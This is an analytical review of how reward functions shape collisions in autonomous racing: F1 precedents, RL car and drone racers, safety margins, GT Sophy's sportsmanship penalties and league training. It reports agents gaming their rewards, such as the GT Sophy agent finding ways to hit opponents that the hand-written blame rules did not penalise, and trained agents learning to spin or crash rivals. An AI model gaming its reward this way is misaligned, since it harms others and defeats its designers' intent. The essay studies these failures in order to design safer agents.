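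*A controversial decision* (1997) records how Max Mosley, the FIA's president, defended excluding Schumacher from the 1997 championship. Mosley said that banning Schumacher in 1998 would not deter anyone, because any driver would accept a ban next year in return for the title this year. Excluding a driver from the championship at stake, he said, meant that "you cannot possibly gain anything by engaging in an illegitimate act". If the crash had put Villeneuve out, Schumacher's exclusion would have given Villeneuve the title anyway.

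In the crash condition, a later ban adds to the cost c, and Mosley thought no ban would be large enough. Exclusion instead takes away the frozen lead d. This is a better design, but it deters drivers only if they expect the FIA to use it. Suppose second place is worth a tenth as much as the title, and a driver is certain to finish second in a clean race. A crash that stops both cars wins the driver the title unless the FIA excludes them, so crashing is the better choice whenever the chance of exclusion is below 90%. After 1994, when the stewards took no action, a driver could reasonably have put the chance much lower. The German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* made a related objection, that Schumacher would hardly care about losing second place.

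Officials faced the same problem in 2021. Max Verstappen and Lewis Hamilton went into the last race level on 369.5 points, with Verstappen ahead by nine wins to eight (Motorsport Week, 2021). If both had retired, Verstappen would have been champion. Before the race, the race director reminded everyone that the stewards could deduct points for unsporting conduct, which RaceFans described as a clear warning. Both cars finished, but we can't tell from one race whether the warning made a difference.

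The four collisions are famous because they decided titles, and many other seasons have ended with two contenders racing cleanly, so we can't tell from these four how often drivers respond to this incentive. But if the FIA's finding in 1997 and Senna's own account of 1990 are right, the danger and expense of a real crash don't always deter a skilled driver.

### Contact learned in simulation

A planner can exploit a crash only if its model includes what a crash does. Many predictive controllers leave this out. In one version of their games, Liniger and Lygeros calculate both cars' progress as if they could drive through each other, then subtract a penalty that grows with the overlap. A planner built this way never predicts that hitting yellow would stop it, so the frozen gap has no effect on its plan. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator with realistic contact can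 discover by trial and error that a push works.

Schwarting, Seyde and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Latent Competition*, trained agents for two-car races in a simulator of this kind. Each agent saw a small overhead picture of the track and controlled its own steering, throttle and brakes. It learned to predict how the race would unfold, then practised against copies of itself inside those predictions. After 500 races, the agents could block a rival by changing their line or cornering early, and could evade a block. They also learned to force a rival off the road and to overtake with a PIT manoeuvre, which police use to spin a fleeing car by pushing the side of its tail.

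They learned this without a progress-difference reward. The track is divided into N tiles. The first car to reach a tile earns 1000/N points and the second earns 500/N. Each car also loses 0.1 points per time step. The reward does not penalize collisions.

Under this reward, a car that is behind can score more by spinning its rival. With a third of the track left, a car that stays second earns about 167 more points from tiles, while one that takes and keeps the lead earns about 333. If the contact delays it by 50 time steps, it loses 5 points. A crash that stopped both cars for good would be bad for both, because each would lose the points from its remaining tiles. A car with a safe lead also gains nothing by hitting its rival, whereas under the progress-difference reward it gains from every metre the rival loses.

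The important conditions here seem to be a prize that only one car can win, a simulator in which pushing works, and almost no penalty for contact. A progress-difference reward makes the cars compete, but so do other rewards.

Schwarting and colleagues also trained agents that predicted each car's movements separately, so neither car could affect the other in the races these agents imagined for practice. Agents that predicted the two cars together won 70 to 80% of races against them after 500 races of training, although they were no faster when driving alone. Their advantage therefore came from dealing with the other car. It is unclear how much of it came from contact, because the paper shows examples of pushes and spins but doesn't report how often they happened or how many races were won without them.

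### Scoring a robot by its opponent's losses

In *Competition-Aware Decision-Making Approach for Mobile Robots in Racing Scenarios*, Ji, Bae and colleagues (2024) built a planner whose only task is to keep a robot in front. At each predicted moment, the robot behind is rewarded for its own progress, half its lead over the robot in front (negative while it is behind), and the sideways distance between the two, capped at 30 centimetres. The leader gets the negative of the follower's reward, which makes the game zero-sum.

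Leaving out constants, the leader's score at each moment is

0.5·s_i − 1.5·s_j − (sideways distance, up to 0.3 m),

where s_i is the leader's progress and s_j the follower's. Dividing the two progress terms by 0.5 gives s_i − 3·s_j, so the follower's progress counts three times as much as the leader's own. A crash that costs both robots a metre at some moment therefore raises the leader's score for that moment by 1.

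The sideways term rewards the follower for keeping clear of the leader. Its sign is reversed for the leader, so it rewards the leader for closing in on the follower. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this might result in collisions.

The planner predicts the follower using level-k reasoning, a model of how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 robot treats the other as a stationary obstacle, a level-1 robot plays its best response to a level-0 robot, and so on. The planner observes the follower for a few steps, estimates its level, and plans one level higher. Because it plans against a single predicted path, the follower's progress is the same for every plan it considers and doesn't affect its choice, as with the fixed forecasts earlier.

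The remaining terms are half the leader's own progress and the reward for closing the sideways gap. Within 30 centimetres, moving a centimetre closer sideways is worth 2 centimetres of progress. The planner moves into the follower's path without needing to calculate that a crash would help, and nothing in its reward penalizes contact.

In simulated tests against ten people using a steering wheel and pedals, the leader kept its place in 91% of 200 runs with the new planner, compared with 79.5% with an ordinary level-k planner. Against a follower choosing paths at random, the figures were 96.5% and 94%, and both planners blocked simulated followers with a constant level every time. The ordinary planner always uses its best reply to the follower's estimated level. The new one mixes in a little of the reply to the least likely level, in case the follower changes level.

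Some of these results were easy to achieve because the follower was barely faster than the leader. Its top speed was 0.61 metres a second and the leader's was 0.60, so in a 60-second run it could gain only 60 centimetres on a leader at full speed, and it started up to 2 metres behind.

The way Ji and colleagues counted successes is a bigger problem. They counted a run as an overtaking success if the follower got past within 60 seconds without a collision, and as a blocking success otherwise, so a run in which the leader crashed into the follower counted as a successful block. They write that their planner does collide when the opponent is "irrationally aggressive", but they don't report how many of the successful blocks were crashes.

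## Safety margins as constraints and as penalties

The progress-difference reward depends only on how far along the track each vehicle gets, so passing a rival with 1 centimetre of clearance scores the same as passing with 1 metre if both leave the same difference in progress. A planner can therefore choose the closer pass even if it has nothing to gain from a crash. The own-progress and win-or-lose rewards don't depend on clearance either.

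### Why plans run along the limit

Leaving extra room around a rival usually reduces progress slightly. Suppose a drone is about to pass a slower one on a straight and has five metres in which to move sideways. Moving 1 metre sideways instead of 0.8 makes its path 3.5 centimetres longer. Most pilots would accept that for another 20 centimetres of room. A planner whose reward doesn't include clearance would move only 0.8 metres, and less if its rules allowed it. So when a rival is in the way, the best plan tends to pass at exactly the minimum distance the rules permit.

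If the planner also models the rival's reactions, as in the method of Spica and colleagues, the progress-difference reward encourages it to approach the safety limit even when its own path is clear, because moving closer to the rival can slow it down.

Suppose two drones touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart, and a rule makes the planner keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. The safety margin is the extra 0.2 metres. Suppose also that the planner forecasts the rival's position, and that the error in the predicted distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A plan that keeps the drones exactly 0.8 metres apart then ends in contact if the rival is at least 0.2 metres, or two standard deviations, closer than forecast.

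| Planned distance | Safety margin | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 m | 0.1 m | 16% |
| 0.8 m | 0.2 m | 2.3% |
| 0.9 m | 0.3 m | 0.1% |

If each pass has a 2.3% chance of contact and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one contact in ten passes is 21%. Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic, because it makes large surprises, such as a rival braking much too early, very rare.

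The reward pushes every close pass to the minimum allowed distance, so the engineer who sets that minimum is in effect also setting the typical distance in those passes and the contact rate.

### Limits, prices and uncertain forecasts

A hard constraint guarantees that every accepted plan keeps a minimum distance from the rival's forecast position, but not from its actual position. It can also leave the planner with no acceptable plan. If a rival swerves across and every available path breaks the limit, the program needs a fallback rule because the constraint can no longer enforce the safety margin.

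With a soft penalty, the planner can always return a path, because even a path that violates the safety margin gets a score. But a large enough gain in progress can outweigh the penalty, and how large it must be depends on the penalty's shape.

Let μ be the progress a vehicle gains for each metre of clearance it gives up, and let x be how far it falls short of the desired distance. If the penalty is w·x, the vehicle keeps the full distance when w is greater than μ and gives it up when w is smaller. If the penalty is w·x², the vehicle maximises μx − wx², which gives

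x = μ/(2w).

A squared penalty therefore always allows some shortfall, because the penalty for the first millimetre is almost zero. With μ at 0.5 and w at 25 metres of progress per square metre, the shortfall is 1 centimetre. The value of μ changes from bend to bend, so a penalty that works on a straight may be too weak in a corner. It may also fail when squeezing past a rival opens a much faster route.

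A planner can also let the margin grow with the uncertainty of the forecast, for instance by keeping two standard deviations of room. If the standard deviation grows by 0.1 metres for each second of forecast, the drones above must stay 0.8 metres apart one second into the plan and 1.4 metres apart four seconds in. The chance of contact at any one moment is then 2.3%, if the model of the error is right.

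The margin is too small if the model is overconfident, and it can cover the full width of the track if forecasts are poor. On a track three metres wide, a rival in the middle leaves 1.5 metres on each side, so a planner that looks five seconds ahead and needs 1.6 metres finds no way past, even though a gap may open later. A rival could also gain room by weaving, since that makes its path harder to predict.

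A planner can arrive at a growing margin without anyone specifying one. Suppose it loses C metres of score for contact and takes the probability of contact into account. Keeping a margin m costs it μm in progress, and the expected cost of contact is C times the chance that the forecast error exceeds m. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the total cost is lowest at

m = σ·√(2·ln(C/(μσ√(2π)))).

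With μ at 0.5, σ at 0.1 metres and C at 10 metres, the best margin is 30 centimetres. Making the penalty ten times larger widens it only to 37 centimetres, while doubling the forecast error widens it to 54 centimetres. In this model, the best margin depends more on how unpredictable the rival is than on the exact size of the penalty.

### Exploiting a cautious rival

The model of Spica and colleagues gives each drone its own minimum distance, and the two need not be equal.

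Suppose red must keep 0.8 metres away and yellow 1.2. If red moves to one metre from yellow, red obeys its rule but yellow breaks its own, so only yellow has to move. On the three-metre track, a red drone in the middle leaves enough room for a yellow drone that needs 1.2 metres, but blocks one that needs 1.6. Red loses no progress by doing this if the middle is already its best line. A wider margin protects yellow from errors but makes yellow easier to block.

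Thakkar and colleagues require the car behind to keep a larger distance than the car ahead, which is a difference of this kind. They want the leader to be able to choose its path without allowing for a reckless move from behind. But when the distance is between the two limits, only the follower breaks its limit, so the leader can force it back by slowing slightly. The limit on lane changes doesn't prevent this, although the leader loses time by slowing.

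The tactic's safety depends on the rival's ability to respond. If yellow hasn't seen red, or has no permitted path left, red's move can cause the crash that yellow's margin was supposed to prevent.

### SGTP's four terms and its check

SGTP, the planner by Li and colleagues, uses both a penalty and a constraint. It scores each candidate path on four terms for each rival:

| Term | Weight | Effect on the score |
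|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1 | Adds 1 if the rival will be within 8 metres along the track at the end of the horizon |
| Gap | 2 | Adds 2 per metre of lead over a rival alongside, and less for a rival further away |
| Blocking | 10 | Adds up to 10 for lining up with a rival 1 to 8 metres behind |
| Safety | 50 | Subtracts 50 times the square of any shortfall below 1 metre of separation |

The planner multiplies the total by 60 and combines it with penalties for departing from the racing line and its target speeds, and for harsh steering or acceleration. Li and colleagues tuned the four weights by hand.

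The constraint is a separate check that discards every candidate coming within 0.9 metres of a rival's predicted position or within about half a metre of the track's edge.

The safety penalty is 50 times the square of the shortfall, in metres, from the desired one-metre distance. A path that passes the check can fall short by at most 10 centimetres, so its penalty is at most 50 × 0.1², or 0.5 points. That is half the bonus for staying close to a rival, and equal to the reward for a 25-centimetre lead over a rival alongside. Despite its weight of 50, the penalty therefore has a fairly weak influence on which permitted path the planner chooses, and it is mainly the check that keeps cars apart.

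The check isn't absolute either. The planner tries 128 candidates at a time, each covering 1.2 seconds. If none passes, it picks the one with the smallest total violation, which is its shortfall in distance from the edge of the track plus its shortfall in distance from the nearest car. Being 10 centimetres too close to another car then counts the same as being 10 centimetres too close to the edge.

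### Forty-two races

Li and colleagues tested the planner in 42 simulated races, one from each of six starting positions on seven tracks. The test car started behind two others, whose target speeds were 10% lower. Each race lasted 50 seconds unless the test car collided first. With a few exceptions, the opponents used the same planner as the test car.

| Planner | Races won | Wins without a collision | Average length of race |
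|---|---|---|---|
| SGTP | 95.24% | 100% | 49.7 s |
| SGTP without the four terms | 50% | 14.29% | 20.1 s |
| Variant without the check | 57.14% | 0% | 2.2 s |
| EVO-MPCC | 92.86% | 2.56% | 10.6 s |

The second column of figures gives shares of races won, not of all races. The predictive controller EVO-MPCC won nearly as often as SGTP, but almost all of its wins involved a collision.

The test car could still win without being in front, because progress is measured from each car's starting position. A faster car that starts 2 metres behind, closes to within a metre and then hits the car ahead can count as the winner. By the end of its races, EVO-MPCC had passed only 7 of its 84 opponents (8.33%). SGTP had passed 63 of 84 (75%), so it was ahead of both opponents in between 21 and 31 of its 42 races, far fewer than the 40 it won.

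Li and colleagues conclude that the check is critical for long races. They base this on the variant without the check, whose longest race lasted 5.2 seconds, but that variant also changes how the planner updates its commands. SGTP picks the best candidate, whereas the variant takes a weighted average of all of them. If some good candidates pass a rival on the left and others pass on the right, their average can run into the rival. We can't tell from this experiment how many of the crashes came from averaging and how many from the missing check.

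The variant without the four terms keeps the hard-limit check, but only 3 of its 21 wins were free of collisions, so the check was evidently not enough by itself. This fits the argument that a planner with no reason to leave extra room runs along its limit, where small errors matter. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the safety penalty, because the variant also dropped the terms for closeness, gap and blocking.

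In a larger test of 105 races between SGTP cars, 96.12% of wins were free of collisions. If that is the true rate, 40 wins would all be collision-free about one time in five, so the perfect score in the smaller test doesn't show that the planner never collides.

The same test added noise to the opponents' predicted paths. The share of clean wins was 97.14% with mild noise and 94.12% with severe noise, so collisions hardly changed. The noise mainly made SGTP race less closely. Close encounters, with a rival within a metre lengthwise and half a metre sideways, were on average 56% shorter with mild noise and 64% shorter with severe noise. SGTP's margins are fixed, but noisier forecasts made it reject or penalise more of the paths near a rival.

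Li and colleagues also had EVO-MPCC chase two SGTP cars whose performance they had cut by 10%. Only 3.88% of its wins were clean, compared with a clean-win rate of 2.56% against copies of itself. They take the 3.88% as evidence that SGTP defends well, but it reflects how often EVO-MPCC crashes more than which planner was defending.

### Teaching an agent sportsmanship

Sony's agent GT Sophy learned to race by reinforcement learning, so nobody gave it a minimum distance. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward used to train it for two events against some of the world's best Gran Turismo players.

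The main term rewards the agent for each metre of progress along the centre line. Used alone, this term gave the agent little reason to overtake, because the agent could follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash.

The team therefore added a passing term. It rewards the agent for each gain on any opponent up to 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead, and penalises it when such an opponent gains on it. The agent therefore has a reason to defend, and gains nothing by dropping back and passing again. Without the passing term, its average score in team races fell from 19.7 points to 14.9, where 19.5 would be a tie.

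Three penalties deal with contact:

- The any-collision penalty is a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever caused it.
- The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the speed difference when the agent hits a car in front.
- The unsporting-collision penalty, used only on the very fast Le Mans circuit, covers contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

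All three penalties are subtracted from the agent's own reward, so they don't cancel out as a shared loss would. None of them depends on clearance, so a pass with a centimetre to spare incurs no penalty. The agent could therefore learn to leave room only from its collisions in training.

Sony AI took several attempts to get the penalties right. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the first version penalised every collision, and the agent braked around opponents and gave way when they approached. With very large penalties, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and drove on alone. The team worried that human players would learn to exploit this caution, just as red can exploit yellow's wide margin.

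The obvious improvement was to penalise only the collisions the agent caused, but the agent couldn't tell who was to blame. Stewards judge blame partly by context, including how the contact affects the cars. The team considered training a classifier to assign blame but didn't have enough labelled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. According to Wurman and colleagues, the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the stewards and test drivers found the resulting agent.

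When a rule fails to assign blame for some kind of contact, the agent isn't penalized for it, but the passing term still rewards any ground the agent gains from it. Training then steers the agent towards the cases the rule gets wrong.

Just over a week before the first event, in July 2021, the agents raced expert players at the game's developer. They pushed cars out of the way and blocked so aggressively that the players said officials would disqualify them from the real event. The team went back to a small penalty for any collision and added larger penalties for the worst kinds. The small penalty applied even to collisions the larger ones didn't cover, and the larger ones could discourage bad driving without making the agent avoid all contact.

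According to Sony AI, the any-collision penalty no longer made the agent timid because the agent had become better at driving close to other cars and had trained against a better mix of opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions in later races. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ended in contact, so they kept away and scored poorly. The earlier formula for the best margin predicts this caution, since the best margin is wider when a rival is less predictable, even if the penalty stays the same.

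Copies of the agent were too predictable to be its only practice opponents. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent following closely then hits the human's car and is penalised. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess and Go, one player's poor choice doesn't get the other player penalised.

The human team won in July by 86 points to 70, and GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. The four agents received two collision penalties and a warning in July, against one penalty for the humans. In the October race at Le Mans, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. By then the agents drove acceptably around other cars, but these few incidents don't suggest they drove more cleanly than the humans.

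People also made up for some of the reward's limitations. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies. The team filtered them by lap time and collisions, watched videos of the best and had test drivers try the finalists. They used a separate policy for the crowded start at Le Mans and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

### A margin the user can change

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the agent with an explicit margin. The agent receives a penalty when the gap between its bodywork and a nearby car's falls below a set distance of up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways, and the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall. Both distances vary during training and the agent can observe them, so a user can adjust its aggressiveness afterwards without retraining.

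In four-lap test races between five identical cars, agents with a smaller sideways margin gained more places when they started at the back. Those that started in front blocked harder and so lost fewer places. Both groups won more often and collided more. With a larger margin, the agents kept their distance, backed away when a rival approached and won less often.

The experiment measures the trade-off directly because it changes only the margin and keeps the same driver, car and track. Some of the benefit of a small margin may depend on others keeping larger ones. The three opponents had sideways margins of 0.5 or 0.75 metres, so an agent with a smaller margin was often racing cars that would move away first. If every car cut its margin, they would probably still collide but lose much of the advantage.

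### Learning the weights from preferences

Choosing these weights by hand is slow. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proposes learning them from comparisons. A person looks at pairs of recorded drives and says which is better. A candidate reward also ranks each pair, by giving one drive a higher total than the other. If there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs).

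It ranges from −1 to 1. A reward that agrees with the person on 100 of 118 pairs and disagrees on 18 scores 0.69.

The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise by small adjustments. The paper's Soft-TAC method replaces each jump with a smooth curve that levels off at both ends. A pair that the reward gets badly wrong therefore has little influence on the weights. Cross-entropy, the usual method, still gives such pairs a strong influence, including those where the person made a mistake.

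For racing in Gran Turismo 7, the researchers compared 79 recorded drives and produced 118 preferences, ordered from aggressive to timid. They kept most of the reward fixed and learned only the weights for overtaking and collisions.

| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | about 0 |
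| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |

The overtaking weight w determines a = w/(1 + w), which sets how much one opponent's progress counts against the agent. The value of a is 0.33 for the default reward, 0.73 for the aggressive Soft-TAC reward and 0 for the timid rewards.

The researchers trained new agents with these rewards and started each one last, behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents collided and left the track more often than the default agents, but they didn't make significantly more overtaking attempts or finish significantly higher. Hitting cars and running wide seem to have cancelled out any gain from the extra effort. The timid agents collided less, attempted fewer passes and finished lower than the default agents.

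In this test, a larger weight on beating opponents and no penalty for contact made the driving more dangerous without making it more successful. We can't tell which change increased the danger, because both weights changed at once.

The learned reward reflected the preferences used to train it, which weren't about sportsmanship. The researchers ranked drives as aggressive partly because they had more collisions and more time off the track, so a reward that ignores contact was close to correct. To learn fair racing this way, someone would have to compare drives by how fair they were, and judging blame would be as hard as before.

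*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* relies more on AI models for that judgement. A language model writes several rewards as code from a request such as "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". The system uses the alignment coefficient to drop rewards that conflict with earlier preferences, then trains an agent on each of the rest. A second model compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person comments on the best one. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. But the preferences used in the filter come from the second model, so if that model regularly misses a certain kind of foul, the filter will tend to keep rewards that allow that foul.

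## Whether training against rivals makes agents safer

A competitive reward gives an agent reasons to crowd, block and sometimes hit its rivals, so training against them might make it more dangerous.

There is also a good argument that training against rivals makes agents safer. An agent that trains alone never meets another vehicle, so it can't learn that one might brake early or swerve across. When rivals are present, the agent encounters them many times, and it can lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards if it crashes. It should therefore learn to predict where the others are going and keep out of their way.

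Two drone-racing studies provide evidence on both expectations. In each, researchers trained policies in simulation and then flew them on real drones without further training.

### A reward for winning

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio trained two drones together, each with its own policy. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while leading and 5 for passing it while behind. Completing a lap in the lead earns another 50. A drone loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race and 0.1 per time step for lesser contact. A small penalty also discourages violent turns.

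The 2-point penalty is only a small part of what a drone loses by crashing, because the drone also forfeits the points from every gate it has yet to pass. On the track with six gates, a drone earns 110 points for leading a whole lap and 30 for following. With one lap left, a crash leaves the leader 112 points worse off and the follower 32.

This gives the leader a strong reason to avoid contact and the follower a weaker one. Suppose the follower could force a collision that exactly one drone would survive, and that it would lead the rest of the lap if it survived. If its chance of surviving is p, its expected reward from the collision is 110p − 2(1 − p) points. That exceeds 30 once p is above about 29%, so the collision could be worthwhile even if the follower would probably not survive it.

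Pasumarti and colleagues compared this method with three others. The first used the same reward but trained the drone alone. The second also trained the drone alone, but rewarded its progress towards the next gate. The third trained the drone against a rival, using that progress reward plus a progress-difference term, which rewarded the drone for gaining ground on a rival between 5 metres behind it and 10 metres ahead.

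The drones trained to win against a rival won 91% of their simulated races on average. On tracks without obstacles, they beat drones trained alone and rewarded for progress in 50 of 50 races on a simple track and 42 of 50 on a complex one. With obstacles, the drones trained alone didn't complete a single lap, because their reward penalised flying away from a gate even to avoid an obstacle. Adding a rival and the progress-difference term to their training didn't fix this, and without obstacles it often led to more defeats. The researchers suspect that the two continuous rewards were hard to balance.

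Most of these results measure skill, and the evidence on safety comes from real flights on the simple track. There, the drones trained to win had fewer collisions per lap than those trained alone with a progress reward. Neither group had collided in the same test in simulation. But the comparison covers only three races of three laps, and the two methods differed in both their reward and whether they trained with a rival.

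### Flying harder against a live rival

Pasumarti and colleagues also compared how one policy flew against a working rival and against a rival that had crashed.

| | Rival still racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 5.9 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Maximum speed | 9.9 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| Speed at the final gate | 8.3 m/s | 5.4 m/s |

Once the rival is out of the race, the drone will collect the remaining rewards as long as it keeps flying, so it gains little by flying faster. When the rival was still in the race, the drone went through the final gate 54% faster. Hitting the frame at that speed would involve about 2.4 times as much energy.

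This is fairly direct evidence that competition increases risk, because the policy and the track were the same in both cases. It covers only speeds on example flights, though, and doesn't include crash rates. A progress-difference reward probably wouldn't have produced the same slowdown, because every extra metre would still have added to the lead.

In one real race, a drone with a slight lead took a wide line into a gate, forcing the other drone to the outside, where it hit the gate frame. The leader touched nothing, so it incurred no penalty, and the crash left it without an opponent for the remaining gates. A penalty for contact between drones wouldn't discourage this manoeuvre.

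The policy also had trouble with unfamiliar rivals. It raced the drone trained with the progress-difference term three times in the real world, and each race ended in a draw because both drones crashed. The policy had a clear lead in two of those races. The other drone had transferred badly from simulation and lost consistently to every other opponent, but its erratic flying was unlike anything in the policy's training.

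An agent that trains with a single partner can become good at dealing with only that partner. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that trained against one fixed opponent and beat it by 14.5 goals to 0.1 on average. The same agent lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent that had trained by playing versions of itself, a method called self-play.

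### A league of opponents

Geles and colleagues gave their drones more varied opponents, an approach called league play. In three quarters of cases, the learning drone raced saved copies of itself from earlier in training, with recent copies more likely to appear. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone for speed, and the other sixteen were saved at various stages while four drones trained together.

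At first, the opponents were invisible and the learning drone could fly through them. Once the drone had learned to fly the course, the researchers made the opponents visible and solid.

At each step, the drone earns its progress towards the next gate in metres, minus a small penalty for turning quickly. It also earns a rank reward of

0.01 × (N − rank + 1)/N,

where N is the number of drones and rank is 1 for the leader. In a race of four, leading is worth 0.01 per step and coming last is worth 0.0025. The drone acts 50 times a second, so leading throughout a 16-second race instead of trailing throughout is worth about 6 metres of progress. The race is 225 metres long, so the competitive part of the reward is small.

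A proximity penalty applies when another drone is less than 20 centimetres away:

(λv + 1) × e^(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1),

where v is the drone's speed in metres a second, d is the distance to the nearest rival in metres, and λ is normally 0.01. At 20 metres a second, the penalty is 0.001 at 20 centimetres, 0.04 at 15 centimetres and 1.2 at 10 centimetres, where the drones touch. It therefore has almost no effect until they are very close.

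A collision also brings a final penalty of 1 plus an amount that grows with the speed of impact, and it usually ends the drone's race. The lost future progress reduces the reward more than the penalty does. At a typical racing speed of 14 metres a second, the drone gains 0.28 metres per step, so with a discount factor of 0.985, its future progress is worth about 0.28/0.015, or 19 metres.

### Sixty-four thousand races

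Geles and colleagues drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from a pool of policies trained in different ways and raced each line-up from 64 starting arrangements. In separate tests, they raced each policy against copies of itself. The completion figures below are the average share of a three-lap race that a drone flew before crashing.

| Training | Mean lap time in mixed races | Completion against copies |
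|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | About 60% |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | About 90% |
| League play | 4.96 s | About 90% |

In the mixed races, the league drones had the highest completion rate and were only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than the drones trained alone, which did not finish most of their races. Under all four methods, most crashes were into other drones, and few were into gates or walls.

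The paper's headline result is that league play halves collisions. In the races it cites for this, drones trained alone crashed 77.99% of the time on average and league drones 23.30%, a reduction of about 70%. These were races against copies, with fields of one to eight drones.

Racing against copies of itself is an especially hard test for a drone that trained alone. It receives no information about the other drones, and because they all have the same policy, they all head for the same racing line. This is why the chance of a collision at the first gate is 85%. The comparison largely measures how badly identical drones perform when they can't detect each other.

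League drones also had an advantage in the mixed races because the pool included policies trained alone and policies that had learned together. They had met both kinds of outside opponent in the league, while self-play drones had met neither. But league drones also did better than self-play drones in larger fields of their own copies. With eight drones, twice as many as they had trained with, league drones still completed 56% of the race on average, and self-play drones completed less.

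### The crash-prone drones that won

The drones trained alone crashed most often in the mixed races, but they also took the largest share of first places. They flew the fastest laps and never yielded. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these drones might be the better choice in a contest where only first place matters.

The most dangerous drones had trained without rivals. They were dangerous because they had learned to fly as though no other drones were there, not because they had any reason to harm a rival. But a team that picked its policy by counting wins would choose them over the safer drones. Competition can therefore favour risk when teams choose which policy to race, even if training against rivals teaches caution.

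### Races against a champion

The league drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss drone racing champion. In five one-on-one races, the league drone always completed the whole course, while Schaepper averaged 53.33% of it, or about 11 of the 21 gates. In four races against three league drones, Schaepper averaged 58.33% and the drones 91.67%. Schaepper and the league drone had both completed every trial when flying alone.

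Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure makes human pilots take more risks, while the team's own drones keep steady margins whether they lead or trail. The claim about human pilots seems right, since Schaepper said that falling behind at the start forces a pilot to take riskier lines. This fits the gamble described earlier for a racer who is losing.

The races are weaker evidence about how the drones behave under pressure, because the drones were usually in front. With a flying start, the best laps were almost equal, at 5.10 seconds for the drone and 5.19 for Schaepper. From a standing start, the drone's best first lap was more than a second faster. This may be partly because the drones started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a podium. The drones also received every competitor's position from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew using the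 view from his drone's camera.

Five races are also very few. A drone that completed only 55% of its races would still complete five in a row about one time in twenty. The two drones also touched in mid-air during one of the five races, so full completion didn't mean there was no contact.

### Separating the causes

Unlike drones trained alone, league drones observe their rivals, practise against many kinds of opponent, and have a reward that penalises closeness and collisions. They also earn the rank reward, which is the only part of their reward given for beating other drones.

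The evidence is strongest for training against varied opponents. The drones that learned together, the self-play drones and the league drones could all observe their rivals, and the paper gives one reward function for multi-agent racing, so the main difference was whom they trained against. Drones that learned together avoided each other almost perfectly by settling on different racing lines. When each raced copies of itself, the drones no longer kept to different lines, and completion fell to about 60%.

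Observing rivals isn't enough by itself to make a drone safer. The researchers trained another version of the league drone that received its opponents' positions as a plain list, without the network component that normally processes them. It crashed more, mostly into gates, and did worse overall than the drones trained alone.

The safety penalties are harder to assess. In a supplementary test, Geles and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 and found that higher values produced safer but slower flight. The differences were modest, with lap times between 4.95 and 4.99 seconds and completion rates between 80% and 95%.

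Setting λ to zero, however, removes only the parts of the penalties that depend on speed. At 20 metres a second, the proximity penalty at the point of contact falls from 1.2 to 1, and the fixed penalty for a collision stays. The paper says its drones learned safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". This is true in the sense that nothing forbids a manoeuvre outright, but the reward contains two explicit safety penalties, and none of the experiments removes them.

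Collision penalties are common in agents that train against rivals. For example, the reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) builds on GT Sophy's and also combines an overtaking term with collision penalties.

### Traffic without a contest

Research on ordinary driving suggests that agents can learn caution from meeting other agents, without any reward for beating them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated vehicles on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 vehicles at a time in a small area. The vehicles earned rewards for reaching points on their routes and driving properly, but not for getting ahead of each other. In 63 tests, two vehicles approached a junction on course to collide, and they avoided a collision every time.

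Sisask and colleagues modelled their system on Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents when it drove among copies of itself.

Varied experience also helps make agents safer. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 50,000 cut the collision rate in one test from 50.1% to 8.7%. With only 10 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate to 37.6%.

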